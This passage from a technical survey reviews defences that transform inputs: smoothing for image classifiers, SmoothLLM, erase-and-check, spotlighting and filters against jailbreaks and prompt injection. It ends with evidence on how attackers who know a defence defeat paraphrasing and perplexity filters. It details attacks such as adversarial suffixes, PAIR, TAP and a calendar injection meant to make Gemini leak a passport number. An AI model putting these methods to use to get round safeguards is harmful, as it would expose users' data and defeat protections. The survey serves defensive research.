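The classifier has to recognise pictures under heavy noise, or p_A will be too low to certify anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained it on noisy pictures, which gives up the main convenience of an input transformation, that the classifier doesn't need retraining. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. The system adds noise to each copy of the picture, removes it, classifies the result, and then takes a vote over all the copies.

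This denoiser has an easier task than the autoencoders meant to clean attacked pictures, because it only has to remove noise that the defender added from a known distribution. The theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as one function f, so a weakness in the denoiser may lower p_A but can't make the resulting radius wrong.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 4% without a denoiser and 33% with one, for perturbations of length 0.5. The figure was 31% when the defender had no access to the classifier's internals and trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52%. Salman and colleagues also used the method on four commercial image-recognition services, which they could only query with images.

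*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. The model runs for a single step, unlike DiffPure, which denoises gradually. Each further step would add fresh noise and destroy information about the original picture, and classifiers did better on pictures denoised in one step. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at length 0.5 rose from the previous best of 57% to 71%, with 83% accuracy on clean pictures. Part of the gain probably comes from the classifier, which was much larger than a ResNet-50 and was trained on additional data. At length 3, the method's certified accuracy was only 13%, compared with 23% for the best rival.

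Certification is slow because it needs 10,000 noisy copies of each image. At the reported 1.5 seconds per copy, one image takes about four hours on an A100 graphics chip. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds on this combination of diffusion model and classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network near the image, and reports higher certified accuracy in nearly a tenth of the time. Its radii presumably also depend on the accuracy of that approximation, which Cohen's theorem does not require.

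### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts the vote to chat prompts. It makes N copies of a prompt and changes q per cent of the characters in each. The "swap" version replaces characters at random positions, "patch" replaces a block of neighbouring characters, and "insert" adds new ones. The model answers every copy. To make a vote over written answers possible, a judge, which can be a list of refusal phrases or another model, labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. The system then returns a random answer from the majority group.

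Let α be the probability that the changes defuse the attack in one copy. The vote succeeds if at least half of the copies are defused, which happens with probability

Σₜ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and α = 0.8, the chance of three, four or five defused copies is 20% + 41% + 33%, or 94%. With α = 0.4, it is only 32%, which is worse than using a single copy. Voting helps only if a typical copy already stops the attack.

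To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. For their suffixes against Llama-2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, the swap version changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 5, about 99% of copies are defused. At q = 5%, it changes eight characters, only four or five of them in the suffix, so α is close to one half and extra copies barely help. (The printed formula for α counts the possible suffix positions wrongly and would give almost zero here.)

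In tests with attackers who did not know about the defence, suffixes succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama-2. The swap version with more than six copies cut both rates to below 1%. A second test used ready-made attacks from the public collection JailbreakBench, with ten copies and q = 5%. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Like the detector that Jain and colleagues tested, the probability filter rejects improbable text.

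| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| Suffix | Probability filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suffix | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Probability filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

The filter did as well as SmoothLLM against suffixes, without needing ten answers. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, whose prompts are readable English, but about half of those attacks still worked on Vicuna and GPT-4.

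Random character changes also lower accuracy on ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and q = 5%, Llama-2's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and 64.3% with swaps. Random guessing would score 50%, so the swaps removed almost half of the model's advantage over chance.

Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids this loss on an instruction-following test by sometimes answering the unaltered prompt. They say it does so whenever at least one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. That would be a mistake, because the original prompt may still work as a jailbreak even if an altered copy doesn't. Their good results would make more sense if the system answered the original only when the model refused none of the copies.

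### Why the text guarantee is conditional

For an image, the system measures p_A on the picture it received, and the theorem covers every perturbation shorter than R. SmoothLLM's formula covers only k-unstable suffixes. The defender can't check whether an incoming prompt meets this condition without knowing whether it contains a suffix and where that suffix begins. An attacker could also look for a suffix that still works after many changes.

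The image proof doesn't transfer to prompts because the attacker's change is too large. A 96-character suffix more than doubles the length of a 72-character request. Swapping characters never changes a prompt's length, so no altered copy of the bare request matches an altered copy of the attacked one. The model's behaviour on one set of copies therefore can't be inferred from its behaviour on the other.

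The calculation also assumes that typos in the harmful request itself make no difference, although Wolf and colleagues found that random typos can make a model more likely to comply.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the main assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna. Attack success did not drop to zero after some number of changes but declined gradually. For suffixes against Llama-2 with k swapped characters, they fitted the curve

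success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

Because of the last term, about 1% of attacks on this curve still succeed no matter how many characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace "always fails after k changes" with "succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes". On their curve, six changes are enough for ε = 0.05. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, this makes α at least 93%. By the voting formula, ten copies would then stop the attack more than 99.9% of the time.

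That last step is too optimistic because the formula requires an ε that holds for the particular suffix in the prompt, while the curve averages over many suffixes. Suppose one suffix in twenty always survives alteration and the rest always fail. The average success rate is 5%, but voting never stops the surviving suffix, so the defence fails on 5% of attacks no matter how many copies it uses. An attacker could also try several suffixes and keep the one that survives most often. The new condition describes measured attacks better than the old one, but it is still an assumption about the attack, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

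### Voting over rewritten prompts

A defender can vote over changes that do less damage to meaning, as Hase and colleagues did by adding noise to token vectors. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses rewritten prompts. In its method, SemanticSmooth, the target model corrects the prompt's spelling, changes its verbs to the past tense, substitutes synonyms, or translates, summarises, paraphrases or reformats it. A small network learns which of these seven rewrites to use for each prompt. Its training rewards refusals of attacked prompts and correct answers to ordinary ones.

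The table gives results for Vicuna as percentages. The first three columns of figures show success rates for attacks computed without the defence. "Random search" is an automated attack that improves a jailbreak prompt by trial and error. The last two columns measure performance on ordinary prompts.

| Defence | Suffix | PAIR | Random search | AlpacaEval | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 86.9 | 68.4 |
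| SmoothLLM, swaps | 2.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 25.6 |
| One paraphrase | 22.7 | 42.0 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 34.8 |
| Vote over summaries | 5.3 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 63.1 | 58.4 |
| Vote, rewrites chosen at random | 8.7 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 68.2 | 56.9 |
| Vote, rewrites chosen by the network | 4.0 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 84.4 | 67.4 |
| Erase-and-check | 1.3 | 15.3 | 4.7 | 62.8 | 28.6 |

Voting over rewrites is not enough alone, since PAIR succeeded slightly more often against randomly chosen rewrites than against a single paraphrase. Most of the improvement comes from the trained network, which may do worse on attacks unlike those in its training. Summaries were the best single rewrite against all three attacks, probably because they drop the most text, but they lowered the AlpacaEval score by 24 points. Changing verbs to the past tense, which can itself work as a jailbreak, was the least effective against suffixes.

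Some PIQA scores are far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the models must often have refused or given unusable answers. Robey and colleagues measured 66% for Vicuna with swaps, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable. SemanticSmooth has no proven guarantee. A formula like SmoothLLM's would need the probability that a summary or paraphrase stops an unknown attack.

### Erase-and-check

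*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) obtains a stronger guarantee by deleting text instead of altering it at random. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

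If an attacker adds 20 tokens to a harmful request and d is at least 20, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter labels that version harmful, the system rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the 20 tokens are. This guarantee is also conditional, but the defender can measure how often the condition holds without knowing any attacks, by running the filter on plain harmful requests. The share it labels harmful is the certified detection rate, which was 92% of 520 requests for Llama-2 and 100% of 120 requests for a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller model.

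A majority vote over the same versions would be much weaker. Kumar and colleagues show that it can certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, because every version that still contains part of the suffix might fool the filter. Erase-and-check can reject a prompt when the filter flags just one version, because attackers want harmful prompts to pass as harmless and hardly anyone wants a harmless prompt rejected. An image classifier usually has no label that is safe to default to, since an attacker may want to change any label into any other.

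The drawback is that deleting words can make a harmless prompt look harmful. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" becomes "How do I build a bomb?" without its last word. Even if each check had only an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by telling Llama-2 to label unclear fragments as harmless and by training DistilBERT on fragments of safe prompts. In their tests, at least 97% of safe prompts passed, but these were short questions written by ChatGPT, about 14 tokens long on average. The large losses in the test by Ji and colleagues suggest that the method rejects many harmless prompts when the prompts are more realistic and a weak model does the filtering.

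The guarantee also requires many more checks if the attacker can add text anywhere other than the end of the prompt. For a 35-token prompt, 21 checks cover any suffix of up to 20 tokens. Covering one inserted block of that length takes several hundred checks, and covering six tokens scattered anywhere takes about two million. Even on short test prompts, checking for six scattered tokens took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught over 90% of suffixes in 0.03 seconds, but without a guarantee. The guarantee never covers an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it.

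### Calls, clean cost and coverage

| Defence | Model calls per input | Performance on ordinary inputs | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a noise-trained ResNet-50 | 100 to answer, about 100,000 to certify | 67% of photographs right at the lowest noise level | Every perturbation shorter than R |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 10,000 to certify, each with a denoising step | 83% right, against 89% for the bare classifier | Every perturbation shorter than R |
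| SmoothLLM | Usually up to 20 | Vicuna's PIQA score falls from 77% to 66–72% | Suffixes that fail after k character changes |
| SemanticSmooth | A rewrite and an answer per copy, plus judging | Vicuna's AlpacaEval score falls from 87% to 84% | Nothing |
| Erase-and-check, suffixes only | d + 1 filter checks and one answer | 97–98% of simple safe prompts pass | Any suffix of up to d tokens, if the filter recognises the bare request |

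The text defences need far fewer calls than the image certificates, partly because they don't estimate probabilities for each input. SmoothLLM's copies can also run in parallel, so running ten on Vicuna took 4.2 seconds, compared with 3.7 for two. Robey and colleagues argue that the computational burden falls mainly on the attacker, who needs about 256,000 model calls to find one suffix. But an attacker can reuse a suffix that works, while the defender must make the extra calls on every prompt, including harmless ones.

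## Transforming untrusted documents against prompt injection

In prompt injection, the attack is in a web page, e-mail or file that a model reads for an innocent user. The user's instruction I and the document T are separate texts, and the defender knows to suspect T. The system can therefore apply a transformation g to the document alone and compute f(I, g(T)).

Defending against prompt injection in documents is easier than defending against a malicious user, whose request remains harmful after paraphrasing. A model rarely needs to follow instructions in a document, so the defender can either mark the whole document as data or delete the instructions. This is harder when some of the instructions are ones the user wants to read, such as a to-do list in an e-mail.

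A system can also block harmful actions, such as a payment to an unknown account. *SPILLWAY* (2026) does this but also removes injections, because a model that has read one keeps following the attacker's instructions instead of doing the user's task.

### Marking the document as data

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed three ways to make the document stand out from the rest of what the model reads. In each one, the developer's standing instructions describe the marking and tell the model not to obey the marked text. Here is what they do to a harmless sentence:

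| Method | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| None | `The meeting starts at noon.` |
| Delimiters | `<<The meeting starts at noon.>>` |
| Marker between words | `The^meeting^starts^at^noon.` |
| Encoding in Base64 | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgc3RhcnRzIGF0IG5vb24u` |

Delimiters show only where the document begins and ends, while the marker appears at every word. Base64, a standard code that anyone can reverse, turns every three characters into four others, so the whole document looks unlike an instruction.

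Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each with a hidden instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded 50–60% of the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, the marker reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with the marker and 1.8% with encoding. An attack counted as successful only if the model replied with only the keyword, so a summary that also contained the keyword counted as a failed attack.

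Delimiters did worse in later tests. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that delimiters reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on a GPT-4o agent only from 42.5% to 30.9%. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that spotlighting gave Llama 3.1 8B no protection when the injected text imitated the document's style.

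### The cost of encoding

A model has to decode Base64 before it can use the document, which is difficult because Base64 encodes characters in groups of three. The same word can therefore be encoded differently depending on its position. For example, a text beginning with "noon" would start with `bm9vb`, which does not appear in the encoded sentence above. Hines and colleagues found that encoding greatly reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy but did not harm GPT-4's on most of four simple benchmarks. They recommend it only for the most capable models.

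Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, found that GPT-4 also struggled with Base64 on harder tasks. Its accuracy on exam questions fell from 83.0% to 44.6%, though its scores on reading comprehension and film reviews did not drop.

Their solution has the model answer three times, once each from the plain document, a Base64 copy and a Caesar cipher copy. The cipher moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so "The meeting starts at noon." becomes "Wkh phhwlqj vwduwv dw qrrq." If the task is to choose a label, the system adds up the three probabilities for each label and picks the label with the highest total. For written answers, it shows the model all three answers and asks for a final one based on them. The table gives results for GPT-4o. Attack success rates are in per cent, and the other rows are scores out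 of 100 on clean inputs.

| Measure | No defence | Base64 | Caesar cipher | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, e-mails | 12.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Attack success, tables | 36.8 | 1.4 | 11.1 | 1.0 |
| Attack success, news articles | 26.0 | 5.7 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions | 79.9 | 64.9 | 48.5 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 53.1 | 5.2 | 14.2 | 52.0 |
| Translation | 49.6 | 14.1 | 7.3 | 44.9 |

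The mixture regains most of the lost accuracy, probably because the plain copy supplies a good answer when the model misreads the encoded copies. But the plain copy is undefended, so the model has to use it for clean documents and ignore it for attacked ones. GPT-4o did this well, but with the open model Qwen-2.5-72B, the mixture let through 5–8% of attacks, compared with 1–6% for Base64 alone. The mixture also costs about 3.5 times as much as a single plain answer.

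Encoding may protect a model partly because the model can hardly read the encoded document and so can't follow the instructions in it. The Caesar cipher reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4 through tables from 34.5% to 1.7%, but it also reduced the model's translation score from 49.2 to 9.4.

### Labelling a text without changing its content

Unlike blurring or JPEG compression, Base64 encoding loses no information, so the injected instruction is intact once the model decodes the document. The encoding marks where the text came from, and the only protection is the model's tendency not to follow instructions that arrive encoded.

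*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a general version of this point. For any reversible marking and any way of reacting to unmarked text, some possible model reacts to the marked text in the same way. Any guarantee from a marking therefore depends on an assumption about the model.

Markers placed inside words may change how text is tokenised as well as label it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test on Google's Gemini that placed a marker after every eight characters of an e-mail. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, which makes this method closer to retokenisation than to labelling.

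### DataFilter

The other approach is to find the injected instruction and delete it. DataFilter is a language model that reads the user's instruction and the document, then writes the document out again without the injection. To train it, Wang and colleagues took 19,000 instructions with accompanying texts. They used each text once in its clean form and three times with an instruction from another example inserted at the start, the end or a random place. Training minimises

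L = −log p(clean text | user's instruction, document)

so the model learns to copy everything except the inserted part. At first it often made up a continuation after deleting something. Wang and colleagues therefore cut some of the training texts short, which taught it to stop where the text stops.

The filter needs the user's instruction to identify which commands are out of place. An early version that didn't receive the instruction blocked every attack on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks for agents that use tools, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like a command, including harmless ones. With the finished version, at most 1.2% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, compared with up to 42.5% without a defence. The agent completed 79.4% of tasks on clean documents, down from 81.4% without the filter, and filtering added about half a second per task.

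Copying a long document gives the filter many more chances to lose content. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested DataFilter on inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. In one task, the model had to find which of 30 encyclopaedia passages matched a summary. DataFilter reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 33%, even though the documents contained no attack.

### PISanitizer

PISanitizer, which Geng and colleagues designed for long documents, deletes only suspicious stretches of text and leaves the rest unchanged. It finds them using attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. If a model is about to follow an instruction, the tokens of that instruction should have high weights.

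The system gives the document to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and tells it to do whatever the document says. The model produces one token, which the system uses only to read off the attention weights, so it does no harm if the model obeys an injection at this stage. Each document token k then gets a score

sₖ = max over layers l of (1/H) Σₕ aₖ(l, h)

where aₖ(l, h) is the weight that attention head h in layer l gives to the token, and H is the number of heads per layer. Taking the highest layer average keeps a strong signal in one layer from disappearing among uninformative ones.

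An instruction usually spans several neighbouring tokens, so the system smooths the scores, finds the peaks and merges those that are close together. It deletes the group with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. It repeats this until it finds nothing more to delete, up to five times.

The instruction to obey the document is essential. When Geng and colleagues replaced it with the user's question, the small model also attended to the passages containing the answer, so the system deleted them. The question-answering score on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

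On six long-document tasks, a strong hand-written attack succeeded 27–97% of the time without a defence and at most 1% of the time with PISanitizer. Across all six attacks tested, the highest success rate with PISanitizer was 4%. Scores on clean documents did not change, and the system removed an average of 0.81 tokens from each. It removed about 90% of the injected tokens from attacked documents, but about a fifth of what it deleted from them was genuine content. This loss mattered most for code, where the score was 0.37 under attack and 0.42 on clean files. Cleaning a long document took about 1.8 seconds.

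GPT-5 was less vulnerable to the same attack. Without a defence, the attack succeeded at most 13% of the time on five of the six tasks and 68% of the time on the sixth, code completion. PISanitizer reduced that 68% to zero.

### SONAR

A filter that is itself a language model can follow the injection it is supposed to remove. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example, in which a paraphraser tested as a defence carried out the injected task itself in 82.7% of cases. The defence looked successful because the target model then received no injected instruction.

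Their own method, SONAR, uses a small model that writes nothing. For any two sentences, the model estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SONAR splits the document into sentences and compares each sentence Sᵢ with the user's instruction I:

aᵢ = P(I implies Sᵢ) − P(I contradicts Sᵢ)

cᵢ = P(Sᵢ contradicts I)

An injected command tends to have a low a and a high c. SONAR expresses both as standard deviations from the document's own average and combines them into a suspicion score:

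qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ)

Suppose the sentences of a technical manual typically have a c of 0.02 and an injected command has a c of 0.20. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss the command, but it stands out within the manual because its c is ten times the typical value.

SONAR takes as starting points the sentences that score at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average, along with any that read like commands. It then adds neighbouring sentences that fit the user's instruction poorly or are closely related to a starting point, deletes both the starting points and these neighbours, and joins up the rest. Adding neighbours matters because injections often run over several sentences. Without this step, one kind of attack succeeded 25.5% of the time instead of 1.4%.

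SONAR always deletes at least one sentence unless the document has only one, because it picks the most suspicious sentence even when none stands out. On clean inputs from AlpacaFarm, a set of short everyday tasks, these deletions lowered the average score of five models by 4.3 points. The real loss may be larger, because the clean texts averaged only 2.2 sentences and the score measures whether the model performed the requested task, not whether it answered correctly.

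The next table shows each method's results in its designers' own tests, which used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. The tests differ too much to rank the methods.

| Method | Test | Attacks that still succeeded (%) | Clean score | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | Agent tasks, GPT-4o | 0–1.2 | 81.4 → 79.4 | About 0.5 s |
| PISanitizer | Long documents, Llama-3.1-8B | 0–4 | No change | About 1.8 s |
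| SONAR | Short tasks, Llama-3-8B | 0–1.9 | 95.9 → 90.9 | 0.04–0.33 s |

SONAR was weaker on documents about code, where 15% of attacks succeeded. That is still less than half the rate of the next best defence in the same test.

### Fixed rules and unfamiliar attacks

Rules can also remove injections without a model. *SPILLWAY* deletes forged chat markers, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. One of its rules matches the template a benchmark uses to insert injections, so good results on that benchmark are weak evidence that it stops attacks worded differently.

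In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) measured how large this problem can be by attacking Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses one of several named options, for example to sort customer messages. They based a set of cleaning rules on only four kinds of manipulation and recorded a digital fingerprint of the code before seeing any results on the other kinds. The rules remove invisible spaces, replace look-alike letters, collapse repeated words and delete sentences containing typical injection phrases. Khan and P also wrote a second, broader set of rules before the tests, but with all the kinds of manipulation in mind.

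The table shows how often each manipulation succeeded against a fine-tuned version of Laya, as a percentage of the items it had answered correctly before the attack.

| Manipulation | Used to write the first rules? | No defence | First rules | Broader rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and bare option names | Yes | 22.9 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Altered characters and neutral filler | Yes | 17.5 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
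| New commands, imitated replies, claims of authority | No | 36.8 | 27.0 | 15.5 |
| Other character tricks | No | 34.9 | 23.7 | 1.5 |
| Disguised commands | No | 15.5 | 11.3 | 15.5 |
| Edited descriptions and decoy options | No | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Long filler, neutral or naming an option | No | 21.6 | 21.4 | 26.6 |

The first rules reduced the success of attacks that used familiar commands and option names by 72%, but reduced the success of attacks that used new sentences by only 27%. They had no effect on attacks that used long filler or decoy options. The broader rules made character tricks almost completely ineffective. Character tricks are easier to block than commands because the character standard lists every character, while no list can cover every way to phrase a command.

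Neither set of rules changed accuracy on the 566 clean items. That is encouraging, but the items were synthetic, and real messages may contain the listed phrases for legitimate reasons. For example, the listed phrase "expected output" often appears in software bug reports.

A persistent attacker can also succeed more often than the averages suggest. With the first rules in place, a typical unfamiliar manipulation succeeded 18% of the time, but at least one of 34 worked on 84% of items. Training Laya on the four familiar kinds worked much better against new sentences, cutting their success rate from 33% to 3%, but it helped little against character tricks. Laya doesn't generate text, so these figures may not apply to chat models.

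Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, found a similar problem with defences for models that do write text. They tested PISanitizer, DataFilter and six other defences on a wider range of tasks and report that success on some tasks often did not carry over to others. They also describe attacks that try to change the answer to the user's own question, which neither marking nor removal can easily handle. If a user asks which camera to buy and a web page falsely states that one model won every test, the page contains disinformation but no instruction that the model could ignore or a filter could delete.

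## Text transformations against attackers who know them

Attackers who optimised through an image transformation usually defeated it. In 2023 Jain and colleagues suggested that text might be different. In their tests, filters and transformations worked much better on prompts than similar methods had on images, and the team found it hard to design attacks that got past them. They attributed this to weak search methods for text and left open whether better ones would appear. Searching over tokens is still slow and unreliable, but attackers have since found easier ways past the same defences.

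### The cost of searching over tokens

A gradient attack on an image can succeed after one gradient computation, while the suffix search took 513,000 model evaluations. That ratio fits Jain and colleagues' estimate of five to six orders of magnitude.

That ratio compares a thorough search on text with the image attack that takes the least computation. Attackers who face a defended image classifier also need many steps. Lee and Kim's attack on diffusion purifiers computed 4,000 gradients per picture, and the standard attack on random resizing used 30,000. The suffix search needs only about 130 times as many evaluations as the first and 17 times as many as the second, and a gradient through a purifier takes far more computation than a single run of a model.

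The attacker also has less freedom in text than in images. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values to adjust, so an attacker can usually meet an extra condition, such as getting past a detector, and still fool the classifier. An adversarial suffix may have only twenty tokens, and none of them can be changed by a small amount.

### Perplexity filtering

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of n tokens,

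perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that Alon and Kamfonas measured perplexities above 1,000 for nearly 90% of adversarial suffixes.

Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set. One version scored the whole prompt, and another scored ten tokens at a time so that a fluent request could not mask an odd suffix. On five models, the windowed version caught every suffix and the whole-prompt version missed at most 1%. On average, the whole-prompt version also flagged 6% of ordinary prompts and the windowed version flagged 9%, with rates for individual models between 2% and 16%. Jain and colleagues call it untenable to reject one harmless prompt in ten.

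They then changed the search to reward fluency as well as compliance. With a small reward for fluency, almost every suffix got past the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. With a larger reward, the model complied less often than it did with the same harmful requests and no suffix. The best variant made the model comply 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, so at most a third of its attempts did both. This is the strongest evidence for the conjecture, since a gradient attack on images would normally have achieved both.

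This evidence applies only to suffixes, because a prompt in ordinary English has nothing for the filter to detect. Pratap and colleagues collected fluent jailbreaks from public sources and ran them on six open models, and the filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports that the filter also failed completely against PAIR. Neither the collected jailbreaks nor PAIR required the attacker to know about the filter.

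### First tests on retokenisation and paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues also tried an attack meant to survive retokenisation. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded with the defence running.

| Model | No attack | Ordinary suffix | Attack meant to survive retokenisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11 | 52 | 11 |
| Guanaco | 33 | 52 | 50 |
| Falcon | 73 | 78 | 81 |

The new attack did no better than the ordinary suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco, and only slightly better on Falcon. But it was weak even with the defence switched off, succeeding only 7% of the time on Vicuna, and the search that produced it never ran against randomly split prompts. Attackers broke random image defences by averaging over many random draws of the transformation, and this test tried nothing comparable. The ordinary suffix still worked about half the time on Vicuna and Guanaco, so an informed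 attacker could have kept using it.

Their test of paraphrasing had the opposite result. They used Llama-2 as the paraphraser and gave the attacker its weights. The search found an input that made the paraphraser return a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They reported only this example and no success rate, but they concluded from it that an attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can defeat this defense. They expected a paraphraser with secret weights to be much harder to beat.

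A later result for SmoothLLM fits the conjecture. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that suffixes optimised against SmoothLLM were no stronger than suffixes optimised against the undefended model. With image defences, however, when attackers who knew the defence did no better than those who didn't, it was often because their search had failed to find stronger attacks that existed.

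### Never write "purple"

When a jailbreak succeeds, it can be unclear whether the defence failed or its designers had a vague idea of what to forbid. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) removed the vagueness in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* by forbidding any answer that contains the word "purple", a harmless rule that anyone can check.

They generated 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word and trained three models of about 7 billion parameters to avoid it. The models avoided the word on 11–15% of the test questions before training and on all of them afterwards, but adversarial suffixes made the trained models use it almost every time. Kim and colleagues then put a defence in front of each trained model. The table gives the percentage of answers without the word.

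| Defence | Model | Ordinary suffix | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Llama, instruction-tuned | 100 | 10.2 |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 100 | 37.5 |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-2 | 99.6 | 17.9 |
| Perplexity filter | Llama, instruction-tuned | 100 | 0 |
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 100 | 6.7 |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-2 | 100 | 24.2 |

The paraphraser was GPT-3.5. The attackers did not have its weights and ran no search against it. They needed the target model's weights to find a suffix, but getting the suffix through the paraphraser took almost no effort. The obstacle that Jain and colleagues had expected was therefore absent, at least for this paraphraser and its simple instruction.

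Two features of the test favour the attacker. First, the paraphraser had no reason to refuse a question about colours, whereas GPT-3.5 sometimes refused harmful requests. Second, the perplexity filter scored each prompt as a whole. Kim and colleagues write that no filter based on perplexity or length could have stopped their attack, but they did not test the windowed version, which had been harder to beat.

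They also point out that a program could enforce the rule perfectly by checking the answer for the word. Transforming the prompt instead relies on guessing which inputs will lead to a forbidden answer.

### Attacks without a token search

The argument about computation assumes that the attacker searches over tokens. An attacker can instead have a language model write an attack in plain English, read the reply and revise the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compared the computation that different attacks need to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests, with no added defence. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, token search took about 400 trillion operations, rewriting by a language model 39 trillion, and ready-made templates 23 trillion. Token search took twenty times as much computation on this model as on the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, while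 templates took less than three times as much.

Google DeepMind ran the most informative test of paraphrasing against attackers who know about it. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, an attacker shares a calendar entry with hidden instructions and succeeds if Gemini 2.0 passes on the user's passport number. TAP and Actor Critic are attacks written in readable English, while Beam Search adds random-looking tokens. The table gives the percentage success rate of the best text each attack found.

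| Defence | Attacker | TAP | Actor Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 96.8 | 98.6 |
| Paraphrasing | Unaware | 77.4 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Paraphrasing | Aware | 95.2 | 31.2 | 4.8 |
| Perplexity filter | Unaware | 99.8 | 65.4 | 97.8 |
| Perplexity filter | Aware | 62.4 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Spotlighting | Unaware | 75.2 | 18.0 | 13.0 |
| Spotlighting | Aware | 82.2 | 82.4 | 64.8 |

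When the defense is paraphrasing, the conjecture holds for Beam Search, which did worse when it had to search through the paraphraser. It fails for TAP, which reached 95.2% after 1,080 queries to Gemini, about 1/475 of the number of evaluations in the 2023 suffix search.

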